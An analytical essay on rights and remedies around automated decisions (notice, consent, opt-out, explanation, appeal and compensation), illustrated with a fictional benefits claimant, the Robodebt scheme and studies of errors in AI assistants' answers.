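People can tolerate more errors in their own filters than in a platform's. Suppose a low threshold catches 97 per cent of violations but also flags 5 per cent of other posts. If the platform used it for everyone, it would remove 49,500 harmless posts from every million. A user who receives a lot of abuse might accept losing one harmless post in 20 from her own feed. Other users would still see those posts, and she could change the setting at any time. Personal filters also suit matters of taste, such as swearing, where a platform would otherwise have to set one standard for everybody.

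But a personal filter does not protect anyone else, so threats, fraud and other illegal content need central rules. If somebody publishes the cleaner's address and urges others to attack her, hiding the post from her feed leaves it visible to potential attackers and may keep her from learning of the danger.

It is hard to tell how much moderation could move to users. The Commission reports that platforms took 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal. These categories overlap, so the figure does not show how much moderation enforces only companies' preferences. LinkedIn and Pinterest record content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules.

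On Reddit, volunteer moderators use AutoModerator, a fairly simple tool that flags posts according to fixed rules. Volunteers can adapt these rules to their community. A forum for benefit claimants, for example, could take "murder" off its list of suspect words because members use it to complain about forms. Vargas Penagos describes research by Jhaver and others which found that AutoModerator could make moderation more efficient, but that volunteers had to correct its mistakes, answer complaints about them and acquire more technical skill. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated tools and more on users and communities, starting in the United States, a change that can give users more say but also leaves them with more of the work.

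### The moderators' work

In 17th-century England, John Milton objected that book licensers would need to be learned and judicious, yet would have a "tedious and unpleasing" job. Today's moderators also have to look at violent, sexual and degrading material. Vargas Penagos quotes a description of the work as "arduous and trauma-inducing", and notes that the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression has drawn attention to its emotional toll.

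Choosing posts for review by score exposes moderators to more of this material. In the example, 18 per cent of the posts in the moderators' queue break the rules, compared with 1 per cent of all posts. A moderator who reads 400 posts a day would see about 73 violations in this queue and about four in a random selection. Automatic removal spares her the clearest violations, which may include some of the most graphic, but leaves her with the posts that are hardest to judge.

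The harm to moderators is a reason not to require human review everywhere. Griffin and Stallman, cited by Vargas Penagos, question whether platforms should add human reviewers merely to give users the dignity of a human decision when moderators' working conditions are so poor. Their objection is strong where the classifier is reliable and a person would add little. It is weaker for complaints, because the user may provide information that neither the classifier nor the first moderator had.

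The DSA requires platforms to report the training and assistance they give moderators. Meta says its moderators receive in-depth training and often specialise, but Vargas Penagos finds little detail about how this works. The staffing figures are also unreliable, since X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Wagner gave Facebook's moderators as an example of quasi-automation. To judge whether that description still fits, a regulator would need to know how many posts each moderator handles in a shift and how often they depart from the software's suggestions.

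## Notice, consent and opting out

Some laws let people act before an AI system takes part in a decision about them, whereas platform users can complain only after their post has been removed. These laws may give people the right to be notified of the system, to withhold consent, or to have a person decide instead. The last two rights depend on notice, because people can't refuse a system they don't know about.

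### Notice before a decision

Under Colorado's bill, a deployer must give people a "clear and conspicuous notice" before a covered system influences a decision about them. The notice must state that the deployer has used or will use such a system and explain how to get more information. The deployer can post a prominent public notice instead of contacting people individually, as long as people can reasonably find it where they deal with the deployer, for example through a link close to the transaction.

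This works fairly well for a job applicant. If an employer puts the link beside the "submit" button, she sees it while she can still act on it. It would work less well for the cleaner, because the fictional benefits agency's model checks her claim every month without her doing anything. She would have had only one chance to see a link on the claim form, perhaps a year before the month with two paydays.

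In any case, the agency would not have to post the notice. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law wrote in October 2026 that the law does not apply to state and local governments. The department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services.

The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required notices to be in plain words, in the language the deployer ordinarily uses with the person, and readable on a phone. Colorado adopted its final rules in November, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general cannot enforce the law yet. The AI company xAI has challenged the law and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask a court to block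 it. A court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the ruling on that request.

Colorado's notice does not come with a right to refuse. The rights to correct data and to have a person review the decision arise only after an adverse outcome. The bill also lets people request details of the system, such as its data sources, at that stage, so it is unclear how much an applicant could learn beforehand. She could still apply elsewhere or send extra evidence. The cleaner, for example, could write to the agency in February to explain that she will be paid twice in March, but only if she knew that the model adds up paydays by calendar month, which she would not learn from a notice that "we use automated tools".

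In California, a business must give a fuller notice before or when it collects the information the system will process, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains. The state privacy agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (CPPA, 2026) require the notice to describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what happens to people who opt out. The business can put these details behind a link, and it can leave out trade secrets and information that would help people defraud it.

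Even this notice might not help someone in the cleaner's position. "Earnings from payroll records" correctly describes a category of information but doesn't mention pay periods. A sentence about a known limitation, such as "our checks can misread wages paid every four weeks", would be more useful than a page about how the model works.

### Explicit consent

The GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions has three exceptions, including the person's explicit consent (Article 22(2)(c)). She must expressly state her agreement, so an employer cannot infer it from the fact that she applied for a job. Her consent must also be freely given, specific and informed, and she must be able to withdraw it.

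Suppose an employer asks applicants to tick a box agreeing that software will score their applications and reject those below a threshold. Each condition affects what the employer has to do:

- *Freely given.* If an applicant can't submit the form without ticking the box, she has no real choice. If a recruiter reads the applications of people who leave it blank, she does, though she may worry that the recruiter will think her difficult.
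- *Specific.* Her agreement to the scoring of her CV does not cover software that analyses her face in a video interview.
- *Informed.* She has to understand that the software may reject her before any recruiter sees her name.
- *Withdrawable.* If she changes her mind while her application is pending, the employer must stop relying on her consent and could have a recruiter decide instead. Withdrawing does not undo a rejection that the software has already issued, so by then she would have to contest it.

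The benefits claimant is in a weaker position because she can't take her claim to another agency. If refusing the automated check means losing the benefit, her agreement is worth very little. Informing her properly is also hard because the payroll data come from her employer. The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), part of the British regulator's draft guidance, warns that people are often unaware of profiling based on information from elsewhere, which makes it hard for an organisation to show that their consent was informed or specific. The claimant might agree to "checks on your income" without realising that the agency gets her wage records from her employer every month.

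The ICO advises employers and public authorities to avoid relying on consent, because people may feel they have no choice but to agree. It also says that asking for consent is "misleading and inherently unfair" when the organisation would go ahead on another legal basis anyway.

In one of the guidance's examples, an employer wants to automate shortlisting because it expects a large number of applications. It can't rely on a contract, since it will never have one with most applicants, and consent is doubtful because of the imbalance of power, so it considers legitimate interests. In the other example, a public authority can't use legitimate interests for its official tasks, so it relies on its legal powers after checking that it has no reasonable, less intrusive way to carry them out.

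The 2026 reform lets British employers rely on legitimate interests, but Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* notes that stricter rules still apply to special category data, such as health information. Explicit consent is still one of the permitted conditions for using such data, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

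### The case for allowing consent

In both of the ICO's examples, the organisation ends up automating without asking anyone, which seems an odd way to protect people from pressure to agree. A ban on consent would also take the choice away from people who would prefer an automated decision. An applicant may expect software to treat her more fairly than a recruiter who is put off by foreign names, and a claimant may prefer to be paid today rather than wait three weeks for a caseworker.

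The ICO's advice concerns only the legal basis for the decision, and an organisation can offer a choice without using consent as that basis. The benefits agency could rely on its statutory powers for the automated check and still let any claimant ask for a caseworker instead. People who never answered the question would continue to be paid. British claimants can also object to the use of their data when an agency relies on its public task, but the agency can refuse if it has compelling reasons that outweigh their interests.

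The objection is stronger when a private company in the EU has no law authorising its automated decisions and can't show that they are necessary for a contract, because consent is then the only exception left. If the imbalance of power always made consent invalid, even applicants who wanted an automated decision could not have one.

A better test of whether consent is free is what happens to applicants who refuse. If a recruiter considers them as quickly and by the same standards, an applicant has little reason to feel pressured, even by a powerful employer. The company should have to prove this with figures for those who consent and those who refuse. An applicant who consents also keeps her right to have a person review the result, so she gives up less than "consent" may suggest.

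### California's opt-out

An organisation can automate a decision about a person who says nothing if the rule only lets people opt out, but not if it requires consent. The CPPA justified giving Californians an opt-out by citing the significant risks to their privacy when businesses make important decisions about them without human involvement.

Suppose the cleaner applies for a loan from a Californian lender whose model approves or refuses loans by itself. The lender's notice must link to an opt-out form. The lender may not make her open an account to opt out, or treat a cookie banner as a sufficient way to do so. It must let her confirm that it has processed her request, and it must wait at least 12 months before asking her to reconsider. It may not retaliate against her for opting out.

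If the applicant opts out before the model starts processing her data, the lender must not use the model on her application. If she opts out later, the lender has up to 15 business days to stop. That is little help when the lender uses the model to refuse her within seconds, so she needs to notice the opt-out link before she applies.

The lender does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must meet California's usual conditions for human involvement and consider whatever the applicant sends in.

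Many businesses will probably prefer offering appeals to offering opt-outs, because fewer people need to appeal. In an invented example, a lender's model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants. Employees have to decide 500 applications if 5 per cent of all applicants opt out, but 200 if 10 per cent of those refused appeal.

If the cleaner opts out, a person decides without seeing the model's answer. On appeal, the reviewer has to consider that answer and may be anchored by it, and the cleaner goes without the loan in the meantime. But an appeal also helps people who ignored the notice or had no reason to distrust the model until they were refused. The cleaner may well be one of them, since she doesn't know in advance that the model will handle her paydays badly. It would be better to require both options, but the regulations let the business offer only one.

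An employer doesn't have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess how well they could do the job, provided that the tool works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. The regulations don't set a minimum accuracy for a tool to count as working, and a rejected applicant is in a poor position to find out whether the tool works.

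### A standing human alternative

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, proposed more broadly that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". They should also be able to reach a person when a system fails or makes a mistake, but this later appeal was not meant to replace the opt-out. Access to a person was supposed to be timely and not unreasonably burdensome.

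One of its examples was an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to prove their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, so many people could not get benefits. A right to appeal does little for people who can't get far enough to receive a decision. Such applicants need an office or telephone line where staff can check their documents, and it has to be open before they ask for it.

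The Blueprint covered public services as well as businesses, but it was never binding. It was removed from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025 and is now in the Biden White House archive. Its idea of an opt-out became federal policy in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to let people opt out of certain AI-enabled decisions where practicable. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced those instructions a year later and does not require an opt-out.

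### Who would opt out, and what they would get

It is too early to know how many people will opt out under California's rules, because businesses don't have to comply with them yet. Research on other choices suggests that the default will matter a great deal. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) reported an online experiment in which 82 per cent of participants agreed to be organ donors when being a donor was the default, compared with 42 per cent when they had to opt in. Organ donation is a very different decision, but the result suggests that a low opt-out rate may not mean people are happy with automation.

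The human route can become slow even if few people choose it. Once the benefits agency's caseworkers have reviewed the suspensions and done their audit, they have time for about 700 more claims a month. They could keep up if 5 per cent of the 10,000 claimants opted out, but if 10 per cent did, about 300 claims would be left over each month. After three months, about 900 claims would be waiting, which is more than five weeks' work. Unless the agency hired more staff, claimants would soon learn that opting out means being paid late.

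A person working without AI may also make more mistakes, as the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed suggest. If the agency's model were wrong about 2 per cent of claims and an unaided caseworker about 4 per cent, the average claimant who opted out would double her risk of a wrong decision. But the model misreads the cleaner's wages whenever she has an extra payday, while a caseworker with her payslips would probably get them right. An opt-out is most valuable to people like her, provided that the notice tells them enough to recognise that the model may get their claims wrong.

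The agency would have to compare the two routes using claimants with similar pay patterns, and establish the right answers from the original evidence. People with unusual pay might be more likely to opt out, which would skew a simple count of errors. The agency should then publish error rates and waiting times for both routes, because claimants need this information to choose sensibly between them.

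A benefits agency has another reason to hesitate to offer an opt-out, because the porter with the undeclared second job would have liked to avoid having his claim compared with payroll records. The agency can let him refuse the model but not the check. A caseworker would then compare the same records by hand and, if she found the second wage, would still telephone the employer.

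## Appeal, correction and compensation

A claimant who did not know enough to opt out can still challenge the decision afterwards. The cleaner must find out why the fictional agency suspended her payment, show that the reason was wrong and get the decision reversed. Even if she succeeds, she might get no compensation for the missed rent, and the model might not be corrected for other claimants.

### What an explanation must convey

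If the agency's letter gives only the reason "Your earnings were higher than you declared", the cleaner can't tell what the mistake is. Like the caseworker, she needs the dates of the two payments, 1 and 29 March. She could then explain, the same day, that she is paid every four weeks.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

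The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The company also can't refuse on the ground that its system is complicated.

A simple explanation may still be false, as CK's experience suggests. An expert in her case wanted the company to disclose its formula, her value for each factor and a year of other people's scores for comparison. The court did not give her a right to all of this. If a company says that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

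Enforcement is the weak point. In October 2019, CK won a court decision in a dispute over a €10 phone contract, but the authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. More than five years later, the Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the Viennese court to apply it.

This right is limited to solely automated decisions, so it would not help the cleaner if a caseworker had genuinely considered her file. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, the cleaner may not be able to use it before the postponed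 rules apply in December 2027. An agency might also explain the model's role ("it compared your declaration with payroll data") without mentioning pay periods.

British draft guidance is more specific. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that organisations must explain the particular decision, not just repeat their privacy notice. For a loan, the applicant might need to know which data the lender used, which risk factors the system identified and, as in the cleaner's case, what period the data covered.

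The Colorado General Assembly gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and to explain how to request more information, including the categories and sources of the data. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so. If the benefits agency took the full 30 days to explain a suspension, the cleaner's month to appeal would be nearly over.

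### Why it happened and what would change it

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency's model recommends suspension when payroll earnings exceed declared earnings by more than £300. The cleaner declared £1,000 and the payroll data show £2,000. The model would not have recommended suspension if either of these had been true:

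- The payroll data had shown £1,300 or less, for example because they included only one of her two £1,000 payments.
- She had declared at least £1,700.

Both statements are true of the model, but she can't learn from either of them what went wrong. The model has no information about pay periods, so a counterfactual about its inputs can't include them. If she took the statement about a higher declaration as advice, she would pass the next check by declaring money she had not earned in that period.

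An explanation of why a decision was made helps a person contest it. If the decision was correct and she can apply again, advice on what would change the result is more useful, but it can mislead her. Suppose a lender requires applicants to have £900 a month left after debt payments. An applicant earns £1,100 a month and pays £300 towards her debts, which leaves £800. The lender tells her that she would qualify if she earned £100 more. She takes an evening job that pays £100 a month but needs a car, and the car loan costs £60 a month. She now has £840 left, and the lender refuses her again. The advice assumed that everything else, including her debt payments and the lender's rule, would stay the same.

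### Correcting data that are accurate

The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate personal data, and the Court of Justice of the European Union regards access to the data as necessary for using that right. The cleaner's payroll record correctly shows that her employer paid her twice in March, but the conclusion that she earned twice as much is wrong. She would do better to ask the agency to add her pay period to the record, since the GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed.

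Even then, the correction may not last. If the agency changes only its own copy, the next payroll update could overwrite it, and the model would flag her again the next time she had two paydays in a month.

Colorado's bill gives people a way to correct factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data, but does not require deployers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. This limit makes some sense, because a lender's prediction that an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of default is not necessarily wrong if she repays the loan. But a score calculated from somebody else's debts is defective whatever she does later, and correcting the debts without recalculating the score would leave a refusal based on that score in place.

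She therefore also needs the lender to reconsider her application, but Colorado requires this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A lender could argue that half an hour of an employee's time costs more than a small loan would earn, so people applying for small loans may have the weakest right to review.

### Human review and reversal

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The benefits agency relies instead on a law that authorises automation, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call Article 22(3) voluntary and argue for a right to contest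 AI-enabled decisions swiftly. "Voluntary" seems wrong, since under the article organisations "shall" provide these safeguards, but they are right that "suitable measures" is vague.

Someone without an income needs a quick review. According to the ICO, British organisations must act on a request for review within one month, and can take two more if the case is complex. These safeguards don't require the agency to keep paying the benefit in the meantime. It could choose to do so, although some people who were not entitled would then appeal just to receive another month's money. For a benefit that pays for rent and food, continuing to pay still seems better, because the agency can try to recover an overpayment but can't undo an eviction.

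The reviewer also needs more information than the first caseworker saw on the screen that misled them. The ICO recommends providing the original facts and requiring the reviewer to consider anything the affected person submits. Spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must be able to request a review. Many organisations don't offer a usable way to do so. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that employers did not consistently ensure that job candidates could challenge automated decisions.

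If the cleaner's appeal succeeds, the agency restores her payment and pays the arrears. The decision settles her claim and nobody else's.

### Compensation

Suppose the cleaner paid £40 in bank charges and £25 for late rent while she waited. Arrears would not cover these losses. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including non-financial damage, caused by a breach of the regulation. But a wrong suspension is not always a breach of data protection law, and she would have to prove that the breach caused her loss, which few people would go to court to do over £65.

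In Colorado, she could not sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need less than half of one more full-time post. People can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

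### Why appeals miss errors in the system

Suppose the agency wrongly suspends 60 people in a year because they are paid every four weeks. Six appeal, and all six win. Different officials handle the appeals in different months, so the agency may see six isolated mistakes. Of the other 54 people, some assumed the agency was right, some could not find their payslips and some were too ill to write. Nobody appeals against being paid too much, so the agency cannot learn about overpayments from appeals either.

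A US lawsuit over care after hospital stays shows how hard it is to interpret the results of appeals. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short coverage for care in places such as nursing homes. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

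The complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. If both figures are accurate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right. Each of the other 99,800 could be right or wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

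A reversal doesn't show that the algorithm was at fault. The patient may have sent new medical records, or an employee may have departed from the algorithm's estimate. The reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate a random sample of all denials.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency loses appeals but carries on as before. The scheme used simple automation rather than machine learning. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes its method, income averaging, which the government used between July 2015 and November 2019. The system spread a person's earnings from tax records evenly over the fortnights in the period, then compared this average with the earnings they had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency.

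In an invented example, a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then has no work for 16, during which she claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. Her annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system therefore finds A$500 of apparently undeclared income in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$8,000 in all. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, she would seem to owe A$4,000, although she owed nothing.

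The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, which an annual total can't show. Austaxpolicy points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that once the system had generated a debt, the recipient had to disprove it, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to demand these documents itself. Because it left that work to recipients, a weak calculation looked like an established debt whenever someone failed to reply.

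The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In court, it admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful.

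Some recipients had appealed successfully long before this. Bill Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, says that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. Shorten was a minister and a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, but the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, also criticised how the department treated these decisions. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging. Because the department accepted each defeat instead of appealing to the tribunal's second tier, the cases did not become public.

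The warnings also did not reach everyone who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key tribunal decision, or legal advice from 2014 that averaging would not be lawful. She said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fair for one manager, but her branch of 400 people could have sorted the decisions by the reason the department lost.

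In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Bereaved relatives had told the Federal Court about suicides that followed debt demands.

### Refunds and two settlements

The government promised to withdraw the debts based on averaging and refund the A$751 million. It had refunded most of this by June 2021, when the Federal Court approved a settlement of a further A$112 million. About 394,000 people shared the settlement, receiving an average of less than A$300 each. Around 254,000 other members of the class action received nothing from it. In most of these cases, the government had recalculated the debt from payslips or other evidence, and in the rest it had not recovered any money.

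The judge cited the case as proof that class actions provide "real, practical access to justice". The class action achieved something that hundreds of thousands of separate appeals probably could not have, but the lawyers settled it without seeing important evidence. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), that evidence emerged only at the Royal Commission. In 2024, two class members sought to reopen the settlement because of it.

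The court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement. The government will also pay up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Under the proposal in the notice, A$71.25 million of the compensation would go to the company that helped fund the case, leaving about A$404 million for claims.

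People could choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The proposed fixed payments ranged from A$350 to A$1,750, depending on the person's category and evidence of loss. Individual assessments allow up to A$20,000 for distress caused by financial loss and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects the first individual payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

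About 125,000 people registered for the class action settlement, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The government had claimed unlawful debts from more than three times as many people. Not all of them would have qualified for more money, but the gap suggests that a remedy can miss many people if they have to apply for it. For the refunds, by contrast, the government ran a programme to identify the debts itself.

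The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) says the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the total of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never owed.

### Repairing the system for everyone

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the department's attention. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that it also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government. Such a body could look for patterns that no single claimant can see, but it would need access to claims that nobody had appealed.

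The benefits agency could start with the cleaner's appeal. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system. But six reversals in a year are not frequent, so the agency should also record why it lost each case, which would let it search for causes such as "two paydays in one month".

The agency could then list every suspended claimant whose records show two paydays 28 days apart. If there were 60, caseworkers could check them all in 30 hours, restore the payments of those who were entitled and send the arrears without waiting for anyone to appeal. The agency could also pay each person a fixed sum for the disruption at the same time and let them claim more for a larger loss. Unless it added pay periods to the payroll feed, it would have to repeat the search the next time two paydays fell in the same month.

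## AI as the main source of facts for a decision

The caseworker who telephones the cleaner's employer gets information that the model doesn't have. Suppose the fictional benefits agency now buys a language model that summarizes each claim file in half a page, so caseworkers no longer have to open the file. The caseworker still has authority, training and time, but everything she knows about the cleaner comes from the system whose recommendation she is supposed to check.

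The summary may contain errors, such as a claim that the cleaner has two jobs. It may also omit facts that matter, such as the dates of her two March payments. And it may make the source of a claim unclear. A caseworker who reads that "employer records confirm her March income" may think somebody contacted the employer, when the model has only read the same payroll feed again.

### How a shared error gets past the reviewer

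In this invented example, the agency's model makes 1,000 wrong recommendations. Caseworkers who read the original file catch 60 per cent of them and miss 400. If they instead read an AI summary that repeats the error in 80 per cent of these cases, they have no reason to object to those 800 recommendations and miss them all. In the other 200 cases, the summary is right and they catch 60 per cent as before, which is 120. In total, they miss 880.

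If *h* is the share of errors that reviewers catch when they have accurate information, and *s* is the share of errors that the summary repeats, then:

share of errors caught = *h*(1 − *s*)

| What caseworkers read | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 600 | 400 |
| Summary that repeats 20% of the errors | 480 | 520 |
| Summary that repeats 50% | 300 | 700 |
| Summary that repeats 80% | 120 | 880 |

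More careful caseworkers would not solve the problem. Even if they caught every error they could detect from the summary, they would catch only 200 in the last row. Training, forced pauses and smaller caseloads all raise *h* but do not change *s*.

The summaries' overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 claims a month, it makes 1,000 errors in 50,000 claims over five months. If the summaries are wrong in 800 of those 50,000 claims, they are 98.4 per cent accurate, and the supplier could truthfully advertise this. The agency needs to know how accurate they are when the recommendation is wrong. They may well be much less accurate in these cases, because the same misleading data, and often the same model, produce both the summary and the recommendation.

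### False facts in two official reports

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had advised the group, and the force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026, he wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

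Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error within a minute, but the advisory group was reading a police report and had no reason to suspect that one of its facts came from a chatbot. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured, so we shouldn't conclude that the chatbot caused the ban. Using an AI assistant is especially dangerous when people have already made up their minds and it supplies a fact that suits them.

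In the other case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. The corrected version, published in October 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

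The department said that the review's findings and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, the false references had never supported them, and the long reference list was a poor reason to trust the report. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field well enough to doubt a title, but a busy official might have missed them.

### How often AI answers are wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of AI answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of four AI assistants. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

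| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent of answers, so the 45 per cent figure is not the share that were false. All four assistants were within two percentage points of that 20 per cent. Lack of context affected 14 per cent of answers. Some of the mistakes could have misled someone making a decision. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Gemini said that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them, not buying them.

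The assistants did worst on subjects that change quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a benefits file, which may contain an old address, a former employer and last year's rent.

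These rates do not predict how the agency's summaries will perform, because answering a question from the web is a different task from summarising a supplied file. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences. Their questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this instruction led Gemini to credit broadcasters with claims they had not made.

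The assistants in the study are also more than a year old, and they were improving at the time. In the BBC's own results, 37 per cent of answers had a significant problem of any kind, down from 51 per cent in a similar test six months earlier, although the earlier test had mostly used paid versions. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer assistants are usually right but still make confident mistakes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test") reports that the chatbots generally answered correctly and resisted well-known false claims. But several gave £8.86 as the amount of a weekly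 payment for asylum seekers, although the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

One of Gemini's errors shows how plausible a wrong figure can be. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A caseworker would not find the error by checking the subtraction; she would need the official figure for January to June.

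The five chatbots sometimes changed their answers from one day to the next, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Asking again is an easy way to find some mistakes, but it won't find errors that the system repeats every time, as the agency's model does with extra paydays.

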